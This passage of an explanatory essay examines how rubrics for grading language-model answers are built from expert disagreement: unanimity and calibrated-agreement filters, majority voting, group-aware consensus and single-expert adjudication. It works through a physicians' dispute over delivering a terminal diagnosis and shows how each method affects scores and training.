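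Better factual knowledge wouldn't settle what a community prefers, though, and a rubric that keeps only minimum requirements can leave out even a widely shared preference. For example, real braille notetakers have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred images with a braille keyboard, partly because it emphasizes tactile culture, but the finished rubric accepts both.

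Johnson and colleagues call their exclusion of disputed features "value-laden". They warn that excluding these features without deeper engagement with the disagreement risks reproducing "dominant or hegemonic views", and they suggest further discussion or measures that allow more than one right answer. They also recruited a small convenience sample. Eight people from Kerala may agree on a feature that divides the rest of the state, and a filter can only remove features that the panel members disagree about.

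### Asking authors for objective criteria

PRBench uses its writing rules to filter criteria before any vote. Akyürek and colleagues told their lawyers and finance professionals to write objective criteria, meaning that a majority of readers should agree on whether an answer satisfies each one. An automated check then looked for breaches of the rules, and a second expert reviewed the criteria.

This rule tests whether readers agree on how to mark an answer against a criterion, not whether they agree that the criterion belongs in the rubric. C5, which rewards presenting "telling the family first" as a good course, passes easily because readers can agree that an answer says this even if most of them think the advice is wrong. "Responds with compassion" would probably fail, although all ten physicians might want it in the rubric.

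Under another rule in the same list, the criteria together should cover every aspect of a perfect answer. If compassion is part of a perfect answer and nobody can word it objectively, an author can't follow both rules and will probably never write the criterion. This kind of loss is the hardest to detect because there is no deleted item to find.

In *Autorubric*, two model judges disagreed on only 14% to 15% of judgments about criteria that asked for a list or for depth, roughly half the rate for critical analysis. An author who wants agreement therefore has a reason to write "lists three risks" instead of "weighs the risks sensibly". The evidence is thin, since the low figures come from 27 and 84 judgments, which a keyword search sorted by type of criterion. Criteria with numerical thresholds had the highest disagreement, 36.7% of 30 judgments, so including a number doesn't necessarily make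 a criterion easy to mark.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried to reduce subjectivity by encouraging authors to state the relevant jurisdiction in the question itself. This supplies missing context and can settle a dispute without anyone deleting a criterion.

### Deleting criteria on which model judges disagree

Automatic filters can do the same job on far more criteria than a panel could. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected ten AI-written financial reports for each of 104 questions and had language models write 14,450 candidate criteria. Three model judges then applied each criterion to the ten reports on its question. The first filter kept only the 3,687 criteria, about a quarter, on which the judges agreed for every report. A second filter removed criteria that didn't distinguish between the reports, nearly always because every report met them, which left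 2,600.

Luan and colleagues compared the model judges with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 marks. When the models were unanimous, the analysts were also unanimous 83.4% of the time, and when both groups were unanimous, they gave the same mark in 98.67% of cases. This is good evidence that agreement among models often reflects agreement among experts. But the models were also unanimous on 569 marks that divided the analysts, so the filter can miss disagreement among experts. The models split on another 245 marks where the analysts were unanimous, so the filter can also discard criteria that experts find clear.

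Strict unanimity has a mathematical problem as well. Suppose that each of *K* judges makes a mistake with probability ε, independently of the others, and that each criterion is tested on answers from *M* AI systems. The judges agree on one answer if they are all right or all wrong, so the chance that a criterion survives is:

$$P(\text{kept}) = \left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CalibratedRubric* that an error rate of only 4.5% would explain why a quarter of the criteria survived with three judges and ten systems. At the same error rate, 6.5% would survive with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40. The actual decline is slower because criteria differ in difficulty, but it is still steep. As systems were added to the comparison, the share of the same 843 criteria that survived fell from 80.1% with one system to 49.9% with four and 24.8%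 with twelve.

CalibratedRubric replaces unanimity with a score for how consistently judges can apply each criterion:

$$\hat q = \frac{\alpha + n_{\text{agree}}}{\alpha + \beta + n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of answers the judges marked, and $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number on which they all gave the same mark. Chen and colleagues set α and β to 1, which adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, so that a criterion tested on very few answers can't get an extreme score. They keep a criterion if its score reaches a threshold, for which they tried 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80.

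If the judges agree on nine answers out of ten, the score is 10/12, or 0.83, and the criterion meets the strictest threshold. If they agree on eight, the score is 9/12, or 0.75, and the criterion meets a threshold of 0.70 but not 0.80. A rule requiring unanimity would remove both criteria.

Chen and colleagues tested the filter on JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human marks. Kappa between the models' majority mark and the human mark rose from 0.604 without filtering to 0.661 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.743 at 0.80. The loss of coverage is clearest on their financial tasks, where a threshold of 0.80 removed more than half of the criteria in each rubric collection. The filter kept 286 of 624 criteria for questions that asked for help with a decision, and 81 of 195 for questions about evidence.

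Agreement rose because the filter removed the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, not because the judges got better at marking. Removing those criteria is reasonable if nobody could have marked them consistently, but not if they were difficult and important.

On the legal tasks, agreement among the judges also correlated only weakly with their agreement with people. The correlation was 0.127, compared with 0.589 and 0.558 on the financial tasks, where the reference marks also came from language models. The model judges marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of criteria as met, while people marked 47.1%. A filter based on disagreement can't detect leniency that all the judges share. It also needs at least three judges, and it brought no gain on two benchmarks that had only two judges.

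Chen and colleagues say that their score measures whether graders can apply a criterion consistently, and that experts may not endorse a criterion that scores well. For the physicians' panel, C5 could therefore pass an automatic filter despite seven votes against it, while a criterion with ten votes in favour could fail because models apply it inconsistently.

Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen in practice. When GPT-4o applied their rubrics to new images, it agreed with the human marker 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille cells were valid. A developer who kept only the criteria that the model marked reliably would therefore keep the one about the cane's colour and drop the one about braille. Participants considered many of the badly marked criteria highly important.

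By contrast, the rewriting that Han and Kim tested uses the same signal but deletes nothing.

### An 80% threshold for the daughter's question

Suppose the ten physicians agree to keep any criterion that at least eight of them accept. They keep C1, C2 and C3, and drop C4 (asking the father first), which has seven votes, and C5, which has three.

| Criteria in the rubric | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
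|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C1 to C3 (80% threshold) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C1 to C3, plus "addresses whom to approach first" | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four answers now tie with perfect scores. A tie between X and Y might seem fair, since the panel couldn't agree which was better, but W also gets full marks without addressing whom to approach first. Every physician voted for an answer to that question, and they disagreed only about which answer. Because no single criterion expressed what they had in common, the filter removed their point of agreement along with the criteria they disputed.

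The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Before deleting two rival criteria, the author can ask the panel whether it would accept a more general criterion that covers both. "Addresses whom to approach first" would probably get ten votes, and it separates the evasive answer from the other three. However, it still gives Z no credit for presenting both options.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. C3 has exactly eight votes, so the rubric would lose it too if one of those eight physicians changed their mind. If one more physician accepted C4, the majority's advice would enter the rubric while the minority's stayed out. *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial intelligence with three human markers per criterion, shows that a stricter rule for combining marks can also change the results. On one criterion, GPT-5.6-sol came first when a system got credit only if all three markers agreed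 that it met the criterion, while Opus-5 came first under majority voting. Averaged over all nine criteria, the choice of rule moved a system's score by at most 6.25 points.

The daughter's rubric could shrink even further and end up empty. All four answers meet C1, C2 and C3, so a filter like Luan and colleagues' second one would delete those criteria because they don't distinguish between the answers. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, dropped 19 of its 1,000 questions because its filters removed every criterion for them. If contested questions are the most likely to lose all their criteria, a benchmark can end up with few contested questions and give the impression that everyone agrees on its subject.

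### Leaving out both sides is not neutral in training

The four-way tie matters most in training. One common training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If the group is W, X, Y and Z and all four score 1.00, *A* is zero for each, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

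So the model keeps whatever tendency it already had. Suppose that before training on the rubric, it recommends asking the father first in nine replies out of ten. A rubric made of C1 to C3 neither rewards nor penalizes that advice, so users will keep getting it nine times out of ten. This ratio came from the model's earlier training rather than from a vote by the physicians, and the panel left it unchanged by staying out of the dispute.

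Training can also change the habit, because the answers tie only when they all meet C1 to C3. If the model's family-first answers happen to mention palliative care less often, they will score lower on C2 and training will make them rarer, even though the rubric has no criterion meant to address the dispute.

Ties are a practical problem in systems that train on consensus rubrics. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three language models independently wrote criteria for each of 5,166 prompts, most of them medical, and a fourth model kept only the criteria that all three had proposed. This is closer to a panel's vote than CalibratedRubric's method is, because it tests whether a criterion belongs in the rubric. During training, the share of eight-answer groups in which every answer got the same reward rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the data to 7.73% in the third. Most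 of those ties were at a perfect score. The researchers don't attribute them to contested questions, and answers will also tie more often as a model improves.

To recover a training signal from tied groups, Zhu and colleagues had another model compare the answers in pairs. It could consider clear medical errors or unsafe claims that the rubric didn't mention, and it produced a usable preference in 90 of 847 tied groups. This is a sensible way to catch a wrong dose, but it would be riskier on the daughter's question. If the comparing model regards telling the family first as unsafe, it will prefer X to Y every time, and the training signal will then favor one side of a dispute that ten physicians couldn't settle.

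Leaving out the disputed criteria can be reasonable. A rubric that kept C4 and dropped C5 would train the model away from the minority's advice, whereas the filtered rubric at least isn't designed to. A developer with no good basis for taking sides may prefer the filtered rubric, but should then sample the model's replies before and after training and count how often each option appears, because the rubric's scores don't measure this.

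### When filtering is the right choice

The strongest argument for filtering is reliability. If three competent judges can't agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds some noise to the score, and a model trained on it partly learns to satisfy whichever judge happened to grade it.

Filtering criteria can also make comparisons between models fairer. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three model judges rank 16 models. When each judge gave every answer a single overall score, the two that differed most agreed on only 7 positions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked another Google model first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2. When the judges used separate yes-or-no criteria, the two that differed most agreed on 14 positions. After filters removed 34.9% of the criteria, all three judges agreed on every position, and the average gap between neighbouring models grew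 by 47%.

Most of the improvement in agreement therefore came from using separate criteria, and filtering resolved the remaining disagreement. The agreement measured was among models, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work.

One of their filters would be dangerous for a contested subject. It deletes any criterion that the two best models fail and the worst model passes, on the assumption that the criterion must be backwards. That assumption is usually reasonable for factual questions. But if the two best models always advise asking the father first, and the weakest one happens to suggest telling the family, the filter will delete C5.

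The third argument is that the remaining criteria form a sound common core. Zhu and colleagues have some evidence for this. Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, each rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the criteria from a single model. A small model trained on the consensus rubrics scored 32.71 on the hard version of HealthBench, compared with at most 26.02 for training on one model's rubrics. However, the experts saw only 17 questions, and each training comparison was a single run. The model trained on consensus rubrics also scored much lower on an instruction-following test (45.29, against at least 80 with any single model's rubrics), although the full method, which also penalized errors and broke ties, recovered most of that loss. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can exclude useful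 criteria that only one or two of the models produced.

The arguments for filtering work best when disagreement suggests the criterion is flawed. If only one model out of three proposes an odd requirement about a drug interaction, the requirement is probably a mistake, and it makes sense to filter it out. Filtering is a poor fit when three physicians out of ten hold a considered view about families and dying patients, because being outnumbered is no evidence that they are wrong.

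The filtered rubric is still partly useful for an AI that serves people with differing values. Everybody in the example benefits if the model mentions palliative care and doesn't guess how long the father will live. But the rubric can't reward the model for showing the range of reasonable answers, or for adapting when the daughter explains her family's customs. Developers get most of the benefit if they use the agreed criteria for safety and accuracy and handle contested advice by another method. If they treat those criteria as a full description of a good answer, they will train the model to cover only the uncontroversial parts of the question.

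### Publishing the deleted criteria

Someone who reads only C1 to C3 can't tell that the panel deleted anything. Publishing the deleted criteria with the votes would let readers see what was removed, and it would take almost no work. For the daughter's question, the record would need only two lines.

| Deleted criterion | For | Against | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: presents asking the father first as a good course | 7 | 3 | Below the 80% threshold; the three opponents support C5 |
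| C5: presents telling the family first as a good course | 3 | 7 | Below the 80% threshold; the seven opponents support C4 |

A hospital in a country where families usually hear such news first could use this record to restore C5. A researcher could use it to measure how often a model's answers meet C4 and C5, even though neither affects the score.

The record of what was removed has to stay with the rubric. Johnson and colleagues explain in their paper that they left out the red tape, but the guide cane rubric doesn't mention it, so a developer who copies only the criteria won't know. Malaquias Junior and colleagues released their rubrics with the outcome of every filter, so anyone can see what was removed and why.

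It also helps to keep each person's votes, not just the totals. The published data for *VABench* contain only tallies, so nobody can calculate how often any two markers agreed or whether one was consistently stricter. In the physicians' case, a reader who saw only totals of seven and three couldn't tell whether the same three people rejected C4 and wanted C5, and so couldn't distinguish an organized minority view from two unrelated sets of doubts. If naming the physicians would make them less candid, a code for each person can replace the names.

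If authors leave out a criterion because it seems too subjective, it never appears in the record of votes. A project with an objectivity rule like PRBench's can ask authors to list the criteria they left out in rough wording, such as "should be kind to the daughter, but I can't say how to mark it".

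## Voting on each criterion

With an 80% threshold, the daughter's rubric had no criterion about whom to approach first. Majority inclusion lowers the threshold to more than half the panel, or at least six votes out of ten here. The rubric now includes C4 (asking the father first), which got seven votes, but not C5 (telling the family first), which got three.

| Criteria in the rubric | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
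|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 to C3 (80% threshold) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C1 to C4 (majority inclusion) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The four scores are no longer all equal, so they can guide training again. But answer Y, which gives the minority's advice, now scores the same as W, which avoids the question. Under group relative policy optimization, the four rewards have a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so *A* is about +1 for X and Z and about −1 for W and Y. Training would discourage telling the family first as strongly as it discourages evasion. Z scores the same as X, so mentioning the family's option alongside the father's adds no reward.

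The method is popular because experts can vote alone and at different times, nobody has to chair a discussion, and a rubric is less likely to end up empty than under a stricter threshold.

### Two keeps out of three

Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, used majority inclusion on a large scale. Their benchmark tests how well a model questions a patient, and has 5,200 invented cases with more than 60,000 criteria for what a competent clinician would ask. They produced the criteria in five steps:

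1. A language model drafts criteria for a case, using a database of clinical guidelines.
2. Other models score the draft and check it against fixed principles, such as covering the warning signs that guidelines require. Drafts that fail go back for revision.
3. Three experts independently vote to keep or delete each criterion, and suggest changes in writing.
4. A criterion stays if at least two experts vote to keep it. The rest go.
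5. The surviving criteria are merged where they overlap and reworded to reflect the experts' comments.

The steps before and after the vote also affect which views end up in the rubric. The experts vote only on criteria the models drafted, and the procedure has no step for adding ones the models missed. The rewording comes after the vote, with no second vote, so an expert may have approved a sentence that differs from the one in the benchmark.

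That last step can help a dissenter. If an expert votes to delete a criterion because it is too broad, it may be narrowed in response to her comment. But if she is the only one who wants to keep a criterion, it is deleted regardless of her comments.

A list of surviving criteria doesn't show which ones passed 3–0 and which passed 2–1. Recording the split would take one extra number per criterion.

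Gong and colleagues also used voting to mark answers, and they tested three voting rules on 300 cases marked by both experts and three model judges. The rules were majority voting, unanimity, and a "liberal" rule under which one judge's approval was enough. Majority voting had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false passes and missed passes) of 75% to 79%. Unanimity usually scored lower, and the liberal rule scored highest, reaching about 79.6% on GPT-5's consultations. Gong and colleagues still chose majority voting for their main results, to limit false passes.

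The researchers could compare rules against the experts' marks, but there is no independent list of correct criteria for testing whether one, two or three votes should be enough to include a criterion.

### The shared criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench relied on agreement among several physicians for only a small part of its rubrics. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the criteria were each written by a physician for one particular question. Another 34 criteria are more generic and shared across conversations, such as whether an answer refers emergencies to urgent care. HealthBench kept a shared criterion for a conversation when most of the reviewing physicians agreed it belonged there.

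The share of votes needed for "most" depends on how many reviewers a conversation has. With three reviewers, two votes are enough, but with two, both must agree because one vote is only half.

Later papers describe the result more loosely. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, lists 3,671 conversations with criteria that "multiple physicians" validated. *RubricsTree* (2026), which trains a health assistant on these conversations, reports "strong agreement" among the physicians and recommends the criteria as a training reward, calling them unambiguous. That goes too far, since the physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's data often disagreed about whether an answer met these criteria.

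The shared criteria are also a small minority. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 6,152 were shared and 35,028 belonged to a single conversation. The description of HealthBench as a consensus of physicians therefore fits only about 15% of the criteria in that sample.

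The overviews met 91% of the shared criteria for accuracy and completeness, but only 43% of those written for a single question. The main reason is probably that general criteria are easier to meet, not the vote. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a Chinese benchmark whose rubric writers used a bank of shared criteria only as a reference when writing rubrics for each case. Eleven models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recurred across cases and 38.8% of the case-specific ones.

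General criteria are probably also easier to agree on, which is a reason to be careful with votes. Among the overviews that passed HealthBench's general criterion about containing no factual errors, 28% still made a specific false or harmful claim that a physician had warned against in the same rubric. When Farrow and colleagues compared correct medical answers with convincing false ones, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. If a panel approves "contains no errors" but deletes one member's warning about a particular drug, its rubric becomes worse at finding errors.

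### How the size of the panel decides a minority's fate

Suppose 30% of all qualified experts support a criterion, and a developer draws the panel from them at random. In a panel of three, the criterion passes if two or three members support it:

$$P(\text{pass}) = 3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

In a panel of two, both members must support the minority's criterion for it to pass, so the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table gives this probability for other panels. Its last column gives the chance that at least one member supports the criterion, whether or not it passes.

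| Panel and rule | Passes if 30% of experts support it | Passes if 70% support it | Someone on the panel supports the 30% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author, no vote | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Two out of two | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Two out of three | 0.216 | 0.784 | 0.657 |
| Three out of five | 0.163 | 0.837 | 0.832 |
| Five out of nine | 0.099 | 0.901 | 0.960 |

Majority inclusion works poorly with two reviewers. If 70% of the profession supports a criterion, two reviewers reject it slightly more often than they accept it. Adding a third reviewer makes inclusion more likely, both for that criterion and for one that only a minority supports.

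A panel of more than three experts reflects the profession more accurately, but this makes the minority's criterion less likely to pass. It passes about one time in five with three experts and one time in ten with nine. Recruiting more experts therefore doesn't protect a minority if the developer counts votes in the same way. However, a panel of nine will almost certainly include somebody who holds the minority view, so the developer will at least know that the view exists, provided someone keeps the votes.

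The result also depends on whether one panel votes on the whole benchmark or each prompt gets a new panel. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions like the daughter's, and every expert supports either C4 or C5 but not both. If each question gets its own random panel of three, about 784 rubrics will reward asking the father first and 216 will reward telling the family first. If a single panel of three votes on all 1,000, every rubric will probably reward the same advice, with a 21.6% chance that it is the advice that only a minority of experts support.

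Using a new panel each time keeps both views somewhere in the benchmark, but it doesn't make any single rubric reflect both. Each family's question is matched to a rubric by chance, regardless of what the family wants.

A second reader can have the same effect as a vote. In ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author reviews every case before delivery. If such reviewers reject whatever they disagree with, a view is kept only when both author and reviewer hold it, so a view with 30% support is kept 9% of the time. Reviewers who correct only factual errors don't have this effect, so it is worth telling reviewers which of the two they are meant to do.

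These figures assume independent draws, and real panels rarely come close to that. Three colleagues who trained at the same hospital and always vote alike are effectively one voter, so they would pass the minority's criterion 30% of the time. A panel of three drawn from the ten physicians could also have produced a different rubric. Of the 120 possible panels, 22 include at least two of the dissenters, and those would accept C5 and reject C4.

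The same arithmetic can also favour voting. If a criterion is either right or wrong, and each expert independently judges it correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three is correct with probability 0.784 and a majority of nine with probability 0.901. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument in 1785, and it applies to much of what MedDialogRubrics covers, such as whether a doctor should ask about a particular warning sign. It fails when most experts share a misconception, because adding experts then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. It also doesn't apply to C4 and C5 unless one side has made a mistake.

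### When the majority on each criterion misrepresents the panel

When a panel votes on each criterion, the resulting rubric can rank answers differently than most of the panel's members would, even if the panel is large and representative. Suppose answers X and Y also differ in how much they advise telling the father at first and in who they say should break the news. A separate panel of five experts votes on three pairs of rival criteria, and in each pair X meets one criterion and Y meets the other.

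| Expert | Who hears first | How much to say at first | Who breaks the news | Answer the expert prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Father (X) | A little (Y) | A relative (Y) | Y |
| B | Family (Y) | Everything (X) | A relative (Y) | Y |
| C | Family (Y) | A little (Y) | A doctor (X) | Y |
| D | Father (X) | Everything (X) | A doctor (X) | X |
| E | Father (X) | Everything (X) | A doctor (X) | X |
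| Result | X, 3–2 | X, 3–2 | X, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 |

The criteria that X meets win every vote, so the rubric gives X all three points and Y none. But A, B and C each agree with Y on two of the three questions, so Y would have won if the panel had voted on the answers as a whole.

Political theorists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a closely related problem, that a majority of people can be on the losing side of a majority of decisions. In the same table, A, B and C are a majority of the panel, but each lost two of the three votes.

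The rubric may still be right. X's criteria received nine of the fifteen votes because D and E agree with X on everything, while the other three only lean towards Y. If each expert scored the answers with a personal rubric, X would average 0.60 and Y 0.40. The rubric suits a developer who wants the greatest total agreement, but not one who wants the answer that most experts would choose. The result also depends on counting the three questions equally. If expert A cares mainly about who hears first, A prefers X, and the paradox disappears.

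The vote totals alone don't show the problem, which is another reason to keep each person's votes. Three 3–2 votes could also come from a panel where the same three experts won every time, and most of that panel would be happy with the result. A quick check is to ask the experts which of a few sample answers they prefer overall, then compare their choices with the rubric's scores.

Voting can produce a worse result when criteria depend on one another. Suppose someone phones a health service about sudden numbness, and three experts vote on the criteria below. All three experts agree that an answer should send the caller to hospital if and only if the first two statements are true.

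| Expert | "Says this could be a stroke" | "Says a phone call can't rule one out" | "Says to go to hospital now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| G | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| H | Delete | Keep | Delete |
| Majority | Keep | Keep | Delete |

An answer can now get full marks by telling the caller only that this may be a stroke and that nobody can rule it out by phone. None of the three experts would approve of that answer. Each expert voted consistently, but combining their votes one criterion at a time produced an inconsistent result.

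Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem also affects voting procedures other than majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all voters equally, and decide every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement. When statements are logically connected in this way, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of conclusions.

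Raising the threshold to 80% doesn't solve the problem for rubrics. In a panel of ten, eight experts could accept the first statement and eight the second, while only six accept both. Both statements would pass, but the hospital criterion would get six votes and fail. Requiring unanimity prevents this particular contradiction, because if everyone accepts both statements, everyone also accepts the advice that follows from them.

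A simpler remedy is to vote on connected criteria together, but the panel still has to choose how. If it votes on the two statements and derives the advice from them, the hospital criterion is included. If it votes only on the advice, the criterion fails 2–1. Because the procedure determines the outcome, the panel should choose it before anyone knows the votes. The panel should also read through an answer that would earn full marks, which would have revealed this mistake immediately.

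### Requiring support in every group

Another way to combine votes is to ask whether each group on the panel supports a criterion, so that a large group can't outvote a small one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used this method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) to choose principles for training a language model, and it applies equally well to a rubric.

A sample of 1,002 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, hateful or unintelligible, leaving 275. The participants cast 38,252 votes, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass".

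Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement *s*, the researchers calculated its group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

*P* is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group *g* agrees with the statement. Multiplying the groups' probabilities gives a score between 0 and 1. If one group unanimously supports a statement and the other unanimously rejects it, the statement scores 0, however large the first group is.

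Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the list of principles Anthropic was already using, so that the two lists would be comparable. That put the effective cutoff at a score of 0.723. They acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold.

For the physicians, the natural groups are the seven who want C4 and the three who want C5. With the observed proportions as probabilities, the scores are:

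| Criterion | Support among the seven | Support among the three | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: law and custom differ | 7/7 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| C4: father first | 7/7 | 0/3 | 0.00 |
| C5: family first | 0/7 | 3/3 | 0.00 |

Each group can now veto the other's criterion, so the majority can't impose C4 even with seven votes out of ten, and the minority can't add C5. The daughter's rubric again has no criterion about whom to approach first, and W, X, Y and Z tie.

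The score depends on which group the objectors belong to as well as how many there are. C2 (palliative care) has nine votes. If the one objector belongs to the group of seven, C2 scores 6/7, or 0.86, and passes a cutoff of 0.723. If the objector belongs to the group of three, it scores 2/3, or 0.67, and fails. C3 has eight votes and fails whichever groups its two objectors belong to. The group rule can therefore be stricter than an 80% threshold, even on criteria unrelated to the dispute over the father.

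A veto is useful when a small group would have to live with advice it reasonably rejects, but it is harder to defend when the group is mistaken. If three physicians wrongly believed a safe drug was dangerous, the same three votes could block a criterion recommending it. The formula counts both kinds of objection the same way, so somebody has to separate errors of fact from differences of value before the vote.

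Whoever defines the groups also decides who gets a veto. Suppose the developer groups the ten physicians by hospital, five in each, with one dissenter in the first group and two in the second. C4 now scores 4/5 × 3/5 = 0.48 and C5 scores 1/5 × 2/5 = 0.08. Neither would pass Huang and colleagues' cutoff, but C4 is no longer at zero, and a developer with a cutoff below 0.48 would include it. Grouping people by their votes, as Huang and colleagues did, makes it harder to dilute a minority. With ten people and five criteria, though, a single changed vote could alter the groups.

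A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so a cutoff from one project is stricter in a project with more groups. Smoothing the estimates can also cause a small panel to reject a criterion that all its members support. With the one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement that CalibratedRubric adds to each group, C1 would score 8/9 × 4/5 = 0.71 and miss the 0.723 cutoff, even though all ten physicians want it.

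Huang and colleagues published examples of statements that missed the cutoff, along with the anonymized votes and their code, so anyone who objects to the cutoff can try a different one.

They also trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public's principles emphasized impartiality, so the cause may be the principles rather than the voting rule. Still, a rule that admits only what every group accepts favours that kind of principle, and answer W would pass it in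 the daughter's case.

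## Letting a lead author or a discussion settle disputes

In adjudication, a named person or a small group rules on each disputed criterion. Unlike a vote, this lets the adjudicator require reasons and reword a criterion so that both sides accept it. Adjudication has four common forms, which give the three physicians who want C5 (telling the family first) very different chances of being heard.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | What the three dissenters can do |
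|---|---|---|
| One expert decides alone | The expert | Offer advice, if the expert asks |
| A second expert edits the author's draft | The author or the editor, depending on the rules | Nothing, unless one of them has either job |
| A separate adjudicator rules on disputes | Someone who didn't write the criterion | Put their case in writing |
| The panel discusses the dispute in rounds | The group, under a rule set in advance | Try to persuade the other seven |

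### One expert who decides alone

Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evaluating AI products, recommends the simplest arrangement in *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025). He argues that most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can take advice from colleagues but makes the decisions. Husain is writing about people who mark a product's answers, but his advice is easy to apply to writing the criteria.

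His reasons are that a single expert ends conflicts between annotators and keeps the team from stalling. Speed matters because he recommends, in hamel.dev's *evals faq*, that someone spend 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 answers after every significant change to the product, which is more often than a panel of ten physicians could meet.

One author is also more likely to produce a coherent rubric. In the stroke example, any of the three experts working alone would have avoided the contradiction that their votes produced. Having a single author also makes someone answerable if the rubric rewards bad advice, whereas after a 3–2 vote nobody in particular has to defend the outcome.

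Using a single expert removes the visible disagreement, but that expert may still be inconsistent. One person can mark the same answer differently on another day, just as the pathologists often changed their own diagnoses. A lone author should therefore re-mark some old answers now and then without looking at the earlier marks.

Husain makes an exception for larger organizations and those that work across several domains or cultures, which may need several annotators. He advises them to measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa if they use several, although he thinks one expert is often enough even there. He adds that a team that seems to need five experts to judge one conversation may have made its product too broad. That advice is sensible for a company selling a contract checker, but a general-purpose chatbot is broad by design, and the daughter could be writing from any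 country.

For her question, the choice of expert decides the dispute. If the developer appoints one of the seven physicians who favour asking the father first, the rubric will contain C4, and answer X will score 1.00 and answer Y 0.75. (This assumes the expert also accepts C1 to C3.) If the developer appoints one of the other three, the rubric will contain C5 and the two scores will swap. Readers will see no sign of a dispute in either case, because nobody asked the other nine physicians.

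### A second expert edits the draft

PRBench adds a second opinion and then a third. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers held a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience. Each rubric went through the following steps:

1. One expert wrote the question and its criteria.
2. A second expert in the same field reviewed and edited them, and sent the author feedback.
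3. An automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules.
4. After data collection ended, an expert who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short written reason.

The finished benchmark has 19,356 criteria, and the 93.9% acceptance rate comes from the last step.

An editor has more options than a voter. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model flags criteria that look faulty, and an expert then chooses whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each one. An independent reviewer reruns the check and deals with any remaining flags, and most rubrics need two or three passes. The expert may be the rubric's author or a colleague. This matters little for a clumsy sentence but a great deal for a contested criterion, since authors will tend to keep what they wrote and a colleague may delete it. A project should specify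 in advance whose decision stands when the author and editor disagree.

Experts may make few edits to a draft rubric because they agree with it, because they are being polite, or because the software doesn't allow the changes they want. *CLR-voyance* (2026) reports a log of clinicians' edits to AI-written rubrics. Spine specialists rewrote criteria that they considered clinically wrong for the patient, while obesity specialists mostly treated the rubric as a checklist and ticked items off. The software didn't let either group change the points, so the log can't show whether they accepted the weights.

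### What happened to the other 6.1%

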